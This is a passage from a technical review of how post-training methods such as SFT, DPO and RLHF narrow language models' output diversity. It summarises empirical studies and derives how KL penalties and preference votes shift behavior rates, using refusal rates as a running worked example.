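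Both posts offer limited evidence because they rely on a handful of prompts and on models whose training OpenAI barely described. Commenters pointed out that the Conjecture researchers had at first compared against the wrong base model. The researchers later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published after they wrote the post, shows that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated after RLHF. One commenter objected to measuring entropy at each token, because it can stay high even when a model's stories are all alike, for example when every story ends at a wedding party but reaches it by a different route.

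Two years later, in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues put a series of models through a controlled pipeline and measured the variety of token predictions and of finished outputs separately after each step. SFT and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently, so the answer to which stage causes mode collapse depends partly on which kind of variety the researcher measures.

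### Asking for a 70/30 split

GPT-4o's 200 identical answers to a 70/30 request come from a larger set of tests by Jang and colleagues. When they swapped the percentages, so that the second option had 70 percent, GPT-4o chose the second option in all 200 calls. It had evidently used the percentages only to choose the more likely option. When asked to give 1 and 5 half the time each and never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the forbidden numbers but also left out one of the two permitted numbers entirely.

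The model's scores were far from a 70/30 split. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, the preferred option's score exceeded the other's by 14.75, which makes the odds about 2.5 million to 1. The log-odds were about 17 times those of a 70/30 split. Without the instruction, the gap was only 6.5, so stating the desired probabilities made the choice more lopsided.

GPT-4o could still describe the distributions. When Jang and colleagues asked for one draw per call, the mean total variation distance over five targets was 0.52, and none of seven reworded prompts, including one that gave the model a sampling algorithm to follow, brought it below 0.43. When they asked for a list of 20 draws or for the probabilities themselves, the distance was 0.03. This is a weak test of what the model knows, because the prompt already contains the numbers and the model can write "0.7 and 0.3" back without sampling.

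Opinion surveys are a better test because the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. On 100 Pew Research Center questions, GPT-4o's direct estimates of how Americans had answered were an average distance of 0.22 from the real distributions. Collecting one answer from each of 100 simulated people gave a distance of 0.46. The direct estimates were closer, so GPT-4o still had information about how people disagree, whatever its training did to its sampling. In a separate check of 100 pairings of a simulated person and a question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

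### Base models against their tuned versions

GPT-4o's base model is not public, so Jang and colleagues tested three families of open models to see what tuning had changed. They used five target distributions: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin flip, a 70/30 choice and two uneven five-way splits.

| Model family | Mean distance, base | Mean distance, tuned | 70/30 target, base | 70/30 target, tuned |
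|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

In every family, the tuned model was further from the targets on average than the base model. On the 70/30 target, two of the three tuned models scored 0.30, the score a model gets by always choosing the majority option. The third, Llama, came within two points of the requested split, closer than its base. Mistral's published recipe has supervised training but no RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause of the narrowing. The debate over text-davinci-002 had ended with the same conclusion.

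Some of the gap in this comparison might come from the difference in prompts. Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so they received three worked examples before each request, while the tuned models received only the request, in chat format. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to isolate the update from tuning, then added a chosen fraction of that update back to the base model. They gave every version the same prompt.

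| Fraction of the update | OLMo-2 SFT, distance | OLMo-2 SFT, top answer | Qwen2.5 Instruct, distance | Qwen2.5 Instruct, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

"Top answer" is the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over the five targets. Both measures rise with the size of the update, even when it is larger than the released model's, so the effect comes from the weights themselves.

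The table also shows that distance from a target isn't the same as sharpening. A model that matched all five targets exactly would average 0.46 for its top answer. After SFT, OLMo-2 averages 0.477, only slightly higher, yet its distance is 0.317. Much of its error must come from favoring the wrong options, or from being too sure on some targets and not sure enough on others. Qwen2.5, whose top answer averages 0.849, is naturally described as too concentrated.

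OLMo-2 is a fully open family with a released version from each stage of training, so the distance can be measured after each one. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. (The 0.317 in the table is from a separate run with the base-style prompt.) SFT and DPO each account for about two-fifths of the total increase. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so these figures don't measure what each method would do by itself.

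Qwen2.5-Coder is evidence that not all further training has this effect. Its developers trained the Qwen2.5 base on trillions more tokens that were not instruction data. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base's 0.203 and far better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.540.

### Three training lines from one base model

Jang and colleagues could follow the stages but could not vary the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) came closer to varying the data by using Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. Olmo 3's developers had taken one 7-billion-parameter base model through three lines of post-training, meaning all training after pretraining.

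In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and then trained on about 2.2 million examples that came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning. Both lines continued with DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

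Karouzos and colleagues gave the models prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, fiction and contested questions of value, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. For their main measure of variety, they converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distances between pairs of responses. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

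| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two model lines with SFT ended up almost equally narrow, but they narrowed at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT on the output of two models. Instruct lost less during SFT and more during DPO, because it had more variety left to lose. The loss was especially large where one might most want several answers. The Think line lost 78 percent of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects.

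Instruct's variety is 38 percent lower than the base model's, but its SFT began from the Think model, which had already lost 62 percent. Training on the broader data therefore raised variety from 38 percent of the base's level to 62 percent. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only ever concentrates probability. However, retraining a collapsed model is an unusual case, and the two datasets differed in format as well as breadth.

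These results support the wedding-party objection. When asked for fiction, the Think model varied its wording far more than the base model did (0.80 versus 0.23), but its stories varied less in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). A researcher who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that training had made the stories more diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning format causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, and variety did not recover. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a filter that drops unlikely tokens, and both settings also reduce variety, so their samples do not completely isolate the effect of the weights.

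### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

A model can become less varied by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model solves an arithmetic problem in nine of 16 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other seven. A tuned model that solves it every time gives one answer instead of eight, and users would not want the seven wrong answers back.

Training can reduce the variety of a model's responses by eliminating errors or by removing good alternatives. To distinguish the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all responses and once over only the correct ones. If the whole drop came from eliminating errors, the correct responses would be as varied after training as before.

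The results depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey formatting instructions, 83 percent of the drop in variety remained among correct responses. The share was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and in programming it was 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. So the claims that post-training destroys useful variety and that it only removes errors are each roughly right for some tasks.

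The lost variety made sampling several answers less useful, even when the answers were right. Taking the most common of 16 answers to grade-school math problems improved the base model's score by 24 points over a single answer, but the Think model's by only 0.4, since its 16 answers were nearly always the same. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, this voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

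Refusals of borderline requests don't allow such a split, because no answer key says which of the compliant responses were mistakes.

### The reply that these models copied narrow data

None of the comparisons so far involves the frequencies in the fine-tuning data, which SFT trains a model to reproduce instead of the base model's frequencies. Skobelev and colleagues write that such studies compare a starting distribution with a target "it has not yet learned".

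The gap between the two baselines can be large. Suppose a base model answers yes to an opinion question 70 percent of the time, and every relevant response in the fine-tuning data says yes. After SFT, the model says yes 99 percent of the time. Its log-odds of saying yes are now 5.4 times the base model's, but its yes rate is also within one percentage point of matching the data exactly.

GPT-4o's behavior may have a similar origin. A person writing an example response to "choose A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent" has to pick one letter, and may well think A is the better answer. If nearly all the writers picked A, always choosing A would match the data. Only OpenAI can check this for GPT-4o, but OLMo-2's data is public, and counting the answers it contains to requests for random choices would test the idea directly. Jang and colleagues instead compared the model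 with the stated targets.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute their largest loss of diversity to SFT reproducing a narrow mixture of examples. Two related teacher models wrote all the examples for the Think line, and those examples covered a small part of the possible responses. The researchers recommend drawing examples from more sources. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, likewise found that synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the collapse in diversity.

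In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favors the individual and one that favors the group. The training answers all favored the same side, by design. Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models preferred that side on nearly all new questions, even in areas of life that the training had left out. This shift reflects copying, since that side's share of the training data was 100 percent, though it would look like collapse to someone who saw only the model before and after. The study measured which option had the higher probability, so it doesn't show how close to 100 percent the sampled rate came.

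Some of that experiment's results seem to go beyond copying. The models also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt explicitly told them to, and they often could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. The training data contained one-sided answers to neutral questions but no refusals to adopt another perspective, so the one-sidedness had spread to prompts for which the data gave no frequency to copy.

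### Entropy and loss at the end of training

If SFT copies its data, a fine-tuned model should be about as uncertain as the data warrants. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) derived a way to check this without knowing the data's true probabilities.

Imagine multiplying all of a model's scores by a number slightly above or below 1, which makes its predictions slightly sharper or flatter. The output layer could have learned this change by itself. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, then, neither direction can offer an immediate improvement. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier is the average score under the model's own probabilities minus the average score of the tokens in the data, so at the minimum the two averages are equal. Write ln Z for the logarithm of the sum in the softmax function. Then

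loss = average ln Z − average score of the data's tokens,

entropy = average ln Z − average score under the model's probabilities.

When the average scores are equal, the model's entropy equals its loss. The loss is the entropy of the data plus the forward KL divergence, which is never negative, so a model at the minimum has, on average, at least as much entropy as the data.

In the refusal example, the loss and the model's entropy are equal when the model refuses 70 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the loss is 1.389 but the entropy is 0.056. This gap means training has not finished, because flattening the model's scores would reduce the loss.

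Zucchet and Linderman tested the prediction on OLMo-2 models of several sizes. After SFT, the models' entropy closely matched their loss on the fine-tuning data. Entropy had fallen during SFT, which they attribute to the low entropy of the data. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2 models moved further from a stated target after SFT. The two findings are compatible if the fine-tuning data was narrow.

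The match between loss and entropy is weaker evidence that the model copies its training frequencies than it appears. It is an average over all tokens, and a response of several hundred tokens may contain only a few that determine whether the model refuses. A model could be very overconfident on those tokens and slightly underconfident on its wording, and the averages would still match. Memorization would also produce a match, because it would bring both loss and entropy to zero on the training data. The derivation applies only to the SFT loss, so it is not evidence about DPO or reinforcement learning.

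### Post-training on varied data

If the reply is correct and narrow data causes the narrowing, the same training method should preserve variety when the data is varied. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that it does.

The training data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, chosen because many answers are acceptable or because people differ. The tasks include survey responses, individual preferences, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence usually begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning for a single pass, with the loss computed only on the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For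 later outputs, it can adjust to the examples it has already seen.

Sorensen and colleagues trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and tested them on new tasks. In one test, each model made 100 attempts at a request with many valid answers, and the researchers counted the different valid answers it produced. In another, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities were from known distributions, mostly of human responses. This divergence is a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, and it is 0 when two distributions are identical.

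To isolate the effect of the data, they also trained on 3,900 sequences of knowledge and skill tasks, whose questions typically have one right answer, and on an equal number of varied sequences. The table shows averages across the three families.

| Model | Distinct valid answers, description only | Three examples only | Description and examples | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
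| Released instruction-tuned version | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Base + 3,900 knowledge and skill sequences | 12.7 | 21.2 | 39.5 | 0.111 |
| Base + 3,900 varied sequences | 21.8 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 0.086 |
| Base + 38,800 varied sequences | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

The column for three examples supports the reply best. Training on knowledge and skills cut the number of distinct answers from 37.2 to 21.2, about the level of the released instruction-tuned models. The same amount of training on varied data left it at 35.5. (The base models do badly with only a description because most of their answers are invalid, not because they repeat themselves.)

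The results in the other columns are less clear. With both a description and examples in the prompt, the two small datasets gave almost the same result. Training on knowledge and skills raised the divergence from 0.083 to 0.111, only about a fifth of the way to the released models' 0.228. Those models had far more post-training, including preference training in at least some cases, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from data and how much from method.

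Fine-tuning could also restore variety to an already narrowed model. When Sorensen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model on the full varied dataset, the divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, as low as when they started from the base. Similarly, in the survey experiments, SFT on human answers brought the variety of already tuned models close to that of the respondents.

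Varied data did not fully replace instruction tuning. The new models did worse than the released ones on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored specific requirements such as a limit of five words. On one of two sets of open-ended chat prompts, they were no better than base models given a few examples. The experiment shows that cross-entropy training doesn't have to reduce coverage, but it doesn't show that a developer can have both that coverage and a polished assistant.

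### Where copying falls short

A few results suggest that models can be narrower than their training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared models' output directly with their training text, which most studies do not do. They had three open model families continue fragments of three to five tokens from that text and compared the results with the real continuations. When the models were sampled at their own probabilities, the effective number of distinguishable continuations was 297 for OLMo against 339 in its data, 242 against 263 for Pythia, and 239 against 260 for GPT-Neo. The models were therefore about 8 to 12 percent less varied than their training text.

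Wu and Farnia's result concerns pretraining data and continuations of two to four tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a fine-tuned model refuses. It also seems to conflict with Zucchet and Linderman's conclusion that pretrained models spread probability too widely. Zucchet and Linderman measured the probabilities a model assigns after real text, while Wu and Farnia measured how similar the generated fragments are, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

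In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute part of the narrowing to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning examples, which would be a failure to copy. Plain copying also can't explain what happened to OLMo-2 and the Instruct line at DPO, because preference pairs contain no behavior rate to copy.

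## How preference training can turn a majority into near-unanimity

Training on preference pairs narrowed the outputs of both OLMo-2 and Olmo 3's Instruct line, although the pairs contain no behavior rate to copy. The standard training objective can cause this even when judges disagree and training works as intended. If 70 percent of judges prefer a refusal, the model that scores best on the objective may refuse half the time, 70 percent of the time or almost always. The rate depends on how often the reference model already refuses and on beta, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

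### From votes to a reward gap

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns pairwise contests into scores. Each response y has a reward r(y), and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and it equals the log-odds that a judge prefers A. If A is a refusal that 70 percent of judges prefer, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. A 51 percent preference gives a gap of only 0.04.

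A reward model learns these gaps by minimizing a cross-entropy loss, as in SFT, but it predicts judges' choices instead of tokens. With enough judgments, it settles on a gap of 0.847, for the same reason that the SFT loss is lowest at 70 percent. This step therefore reproduces the frequency of judges' choices rather than the frequency of a behavior.

### What the penalty does to the gap

Let m be the reference model's probability of refusing and q the trained model's. Assume for now that all refusals have the reward r(A) and all compliant responses have the reward r(B). RLHF then maximizes the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the model to its reference:

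J(q) = q r(A) + (1 − q) r(B) − β [q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))].

The slope of J is the reward gap minus β times the difference between the two models' log-odds. It falls steadily as q rises, so J has a single maximum, where the slope is zero:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(m/(1 − m)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by (7/3)^(1/β). In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove a version for any number of responses, in which the best model multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. They also show that DPO has the same optimum when trained on the true preference shares.

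The table shows the best refusal rate for three reference models when 70 percent of judges prefer refusing.

| Beta | Reference refuses 50% | Reference refuses 30% | Reference refuses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 70% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 96.7% | 41.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.95% | 98.0% |

With an even reference model, the rate equals the judges' share only at a beta of 1. Below that, the model exaggerates the majority, and its log-odds are 1/β times the judges' log-odds. (Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect on a model's scores.)

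A beta of 1 doesn't guarantee that the trained model will match the judges' preferences, because its behavior also depends on the reference model. If the reference model refuses 30 percent of the time, its log-odds of refusing are −0.847, which exactly cancel the judges' preference and produce an even split. If the reference model almost never refuses, the trained model complies about 98 percent of the time, even though 70 percent of the judges prefer refusal. The same objective can therefore nearly eliminate the behavior preferred by either the majority or the minority. The formula stretches the judges' log-odds by multiplying them by 1/β and shifts them by adding the reference model's log-odds, two effects that can't be distinguished using a single dataset.

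Korbak and Perez interpret the penalty as Bayesian inference, which makes the exponent easier to understand. The reference model is the prior belief, and the reward is evidence that updates it. With a beta of 1, the judges' 7-to-3 preference counts once. With a beta of 0.2, it counts five times, as if five independent observations had each favored refusing by 7 to 3, even though the judges are no less divided.

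Beta values can be compared across projects only if the rewards use the same scale, because only the ratio of the reward gap to beta matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. GX-Chen and colleagues say that beta is commonly set to 0.001. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally probable alternative. If the rewards were on the Bradley–Terry scale, even a 51/49 split among judges would produce odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1.

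The assumption that every refusal earns the same reward also matters. Suppose all refusals have a reward of 0.847, while 90 percent of the reference model's compliant responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10 percent have a reward of 1.5. Judges would prefer the refusal in about 66 percent of mixed pairs. If the reference model refuses half the time, the optimal policy refuses 63 percent of the time at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.1, it complies 98.6 percent of the time, nearly always with one of the high-reward responses. A weak penalty favors the behavior with the best individual responses, even if the other behavior wins most comparisons.

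### The same judgments as supervised examples

A developer could instead discard the rejected responses and use the preferred ones for SFT. SFT would then push the model toward refusing as often as the preferred responses do. That rate can differ from the share of judges who prefer refusing, depending on how the developer collects the pairs.

| Pairs and judgments | Preferred responses that refuse |
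|---|---|
| One refusal and one compliant response, one judge per pair | 70% |
| The same pairs, majority vote of three judges | 78% |
| The same pairs, majority vote of very many judges | nearly 100% |
| Two samples from a model that refuses half the time, one judge | 60% |
| Two samples from a model that refuses 30% of the time, one judge | 38% |

The last two figures are lower because many pairs contain two responses of the same kind. If a model refuses half the time, a quarter of its pairs contain two refusals and a quarter contain none. The judges' preference affects only the remaining half, so the total is 25 percent plus 70 percent of 50 percent, or 60 percent.

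SFT on any of these datasets would train the model to match the share in the right-hand column. A majority vote among divided judges can therefore make the data nearly unanimous before training begins.

Repeatedly training a model on preferred responses can also exaggerate a majority, even if every round of SFT matches its data perfectly. If a model starts at 50 percent refusals and trains on the preferred response from each pair of its own samples, its refusal rate would rise to 60, 70, 78 and then 85 percent over four rounds. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, methods that train a model on its own high-reward samples are supervised learning toward a target defined by the rewards.

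### Pairs that only one judge sees

For each pair of responses in DPO's training data, let h be how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The pair's loss is −ln σ(βh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts log-odds to a probability.

If many judges compare the same two responses and 70 percent choose the refusal, the average loss is

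−0.7 ln σ(βh) − 0.3 ln σ(−βh).

This loss is lowest when σ(βh) is 0.7, so h is 0.847/β. RLHF gives the same result, so the rates in the beta table apply. If only one judge sees the pair, the second term disappears. The remaining loss keeps falling as h grows, so at any beta the ideal solution gives the rejected response zero probability.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a divided preference can look unanimous when only a few people judge it. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and DPO will then treat the preference as certain, which implies an infinite reward gap. The KL penalty can't counteract this, because an infinite gap divided by any finite beta is still infinite. They argue that RLHF is less prone to this problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

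They demonstrated the problem with three abstract options and no language model. The data contained one judgment for each pair of options, and the judgments ranked the options consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put nearly all the probability on the top-ranked option at every penalty strength they tried.

The program in this experiment could set each option's probability freely, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, which can restore a finite optimum. If 70 percent of single judgments on similar prompts favor refusing, and the model can't tell which prompts belong to the other 30 percent, the judgments act like repeated votes on one pair. The solution diverges only if the model memorizes individual pairs.

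As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error. For a single judgment, the target for h is 1/(2β), so the penalty keeps its influence. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimum as the reference probability multiplied by exp(win rate / penalty strength). The multiplier is bounded because win rates can't exceed 1.

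However, IPO doesn't make the model's refusal rate match the share of judges who prefer refusal. If the reference model is evenly split and 70 percent of judgments favor refusing, the target refusal rate is 55 percent when beta is 1 and 88 percent when beta is 0.1. If there is only one judgment and it favors refusing, the targets are 62 and 99.3 percent.

### How far training gets before it stops

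A training run may end well before it reaches the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds between two outcomes change under idealized training that maximizes average reward without a penalty. For a choice between refusing and complying, their equation gives

rate of change of the log-odds = 2q(1 − q) × reward gap.

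The factor q(1 − q) shrinks as one behavior becomes nearly certain, because the model rarely produces the other, leaving little to compare. At a constant learning rate, going from 90 to 99 percent refusals takes about seven times as long as going from 50 to 90, and going from 99 to 99.9 takes nearly ten times as long as that. A penalty slows the approach further, so a run with an optimum of 99.98 percent might stop at 90 or 95.

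Training can also make a model favor one of two behaviors that earn equal rewards. Sinha and colleagues argue that the more likely behavior receives larger updates, which increase its lead. Their equation implies this only if some third outcome earns a lower reward. If refusing and complying are the only outcomes and earn equal rewards, neither reward is above average, so their probabilities don't change.

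Suppose 10 percent of a model's responses are garbled and receive a reward of 0, while refusals and compliant answers both receive 1. Among the readable responses, 70 percent are refusals. As training cuts the garbled share from 10 to 1 percent, each step makes both refusals and compliant answers more likely, but it raises refusals more because they are more common. By the end, about 84 percent of readable responses are refusals, even though both kinds of response received the same reward.

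With a KL penalty, equal rewards should eventually leave the two behaviors at their original odds. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the correct format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1. Because the original model favored 1, any run that settled on 2 had not reached the optimum. This suggests that the course of training, as well as the optimum, contributed to the collapse.

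Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current frequency among the sampled responses, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. At equilibrium, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0.7 for refusing and 0.3 for complying, the model would refuse 70% of the time, whereas ordinary reward maximization would lead it to refuse every time. In a two-dimensional grid task with several equally good destinations, the method reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. That task used a small grid and a known reward, so it was much easier than judging free text.

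### Judges who disagree as groups

A 70 percent preference for refusal can arise in two ways. Every judge may choose refusal 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of judges may always choose it while the rest never do. A reward model trained only on pooled judgments learns a reward gap of 0.847 in both cases. If the reference model refuses half the time and beta is 0.2, then in the second case the 30 percent of judges who never choose refusal would get the behavior they want in only 1.4 percent of responses.

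Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model averages the preferences of different groups, weighted by each group's share of the judgments. They also derive a lower bound on how much worse the resulting model serves a group than a model trained on that group's preferences alone would. This bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

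One experiment illustrated the problem with movie reviews and two simulated groups of judges. The majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. A model trained on the combined preferences wrote very positive reviews but didn't follow the minority's preference for short ones.

A short, positive review would have pleased both groups. Averaging alone should have left some reward for brevity, so its complete neglect goes beyond what the theorem implies. The experiment also doesn't show how the rates of two opposing behaviors change. Its models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, are now several generations old. GX-Chen and colleagues' later tests used newer Qwen models, but they examined collapse among good answers, not disagreement between groups.

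Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting the judgments into groups, fitting a reward model to each, and training the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. This protects minorities but doesn't reproduce their share of the population. If two groups wanted opposite behaviors equally strongly, and the reference model showed each behavior half the time, the best policy under this objective would be a 50/50 split, whether the groups were 70 and 30 percent of the population or 95 and 5.

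### Changing the direction of the penalty

The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, so a developer might hope that a forward one, with the reference model first, would preserve the minority behavior. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it changes the target without guaranteeing coverage. Under a forward penalty, the best model gives response y the probability

β × reference probability of y / (Λ − r(y)),

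where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For an even reference model and a 70 percent preference, the two penalties lead to these refusal rates:

| Beta | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 78.6% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 94.4% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | 99.94% |

The minority behavior nearly vanishes under both penalties when beta is small enough. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on beta, the rewards and the reference probabilities, not on the direction of the divergence. That fits the bottom row but understates the difference between the penalties at moderate values of beta. When beta is 0.1, a model with the forward penalty complies more than 250 times as often as one with the reverse penalty. When beta is small, the compliance rate falls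 roughly in proportion to beta with the forward penalty and exponentially in 1/beta with the reverse penalty.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to stop reinforcement learning from reducing a model's chance of giving at least one correct answer in several attempts. They are not concerned with whether a behavior rate matches a vote, but the table supports their view that the choice of divergence matters.

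Neither direction helps a rare response catch up with an equally rewarded common one. If the reference model gives one good answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the judges like both equally, the best model keeps them at 9 to 1, even with a lower beta.

If the rarer response has the higher reward, beta determines which response dominates under the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues built a simulation in which the more common response had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0. Their formula predicted that the dominant response would switch at a beta of about 0.132, and in the trained policies it switched between 0.10 and 0.15.

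### Targets that keep both behaviors

For two behaviors, it is easy to write an objective that matches the judges. Replace the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the model's own entropy, which is highest at an even split. The optimum then satisfies

ln(q/(1 − q)) = r(A) − r(B),

so q is 70 percent whatever the reference model does. This works because the bonus has a weight of exactly 1. A smaller weight would exaggerate the majority just as a small beta does.

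Free text makes this harder because the objective applies to whole responses. Each response would receive a probability proportional to exp(r), so a behavior would gain probability just by having more possible wordings. Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable refusals and 10,000 acceptable compliant answers, and each refusal has 7/3 times the weight of a compliant answer. The model would refuse only 19 percent of the time, even though 70 percent of judges would prefer any given refusal to any given compliant answer.

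Meaningless strings of tokens are a worse problem because they vastly outnumber sensible responses, and the entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading probability over them unless the reward model gives all of them extremely low scores. A developer can reduce this problem by applying the bonus only to responses that have a reasonably high probability under the reference model and keeping the KL penalty for the rest. This preserves the judges' odds between individual responses that receive the bonus, but each behavior's total probability still depends on how many wordings it has.

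GX-Chen and colleagues take a different approach with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a reward threshold for a good response. In each batch, the program picks the good response that the reference model finds most likely and uses it as an anchor. It then replaces the reward of every other good response with

anchor's reward + β × (ln reference probability of the anchor − ln reference probability of the response).

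The addition to the reward is larger for responses that are less likely under the reference model. At the optimum, it exactly cancels the differences in the reference model's probabilities, so all responses that meet the threshold end up equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both numbers almost equally often while still using the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests and used a second reward model to score its answers to a separate set of creative questions. Distinct answers are the average number of functionally different responses, and semantic variety measures how much the responses differ in meaning.

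| Qwen3-1.7B | Score on new questions | Distinct answers | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, the method that MARA modified | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the scores, and its forward version produced the most distinct answers. But semantic variety stayed below its starting level with every method, and was lowest for MARA with a reverse penalty. The gains in distinct answers are modest compared with their standard errors of about 0.25.

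MARA aims to make individual responses that pass a threshold equally likely, rather than to match the frequencies in the training data. If refusals and compliant answers all pass, it makes them equally likely whether judges prefer refusals by 51 or 90 percent. If only refusals pass, it protects variety among refusals and leaves compliance to the ordinary objective. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to sample from distributions stated in a prompt, also treats restoring diversity as no substitute for preserving a particular distribution.

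Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use reinforcement learning to train a model to write several candidate answers in one response instead of choosing one, for example when a medical case allows more than one diagnosis. Such a response can tell a user about the alternatives, but a model can't both refuse a request and carry it out in the same reply.

### Judges' taste for familiar text

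The derivations so far take the judges' votes as a fair measure of what they want. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people also favor text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = true usefulness + α × ln(reference probability of y) + noise,

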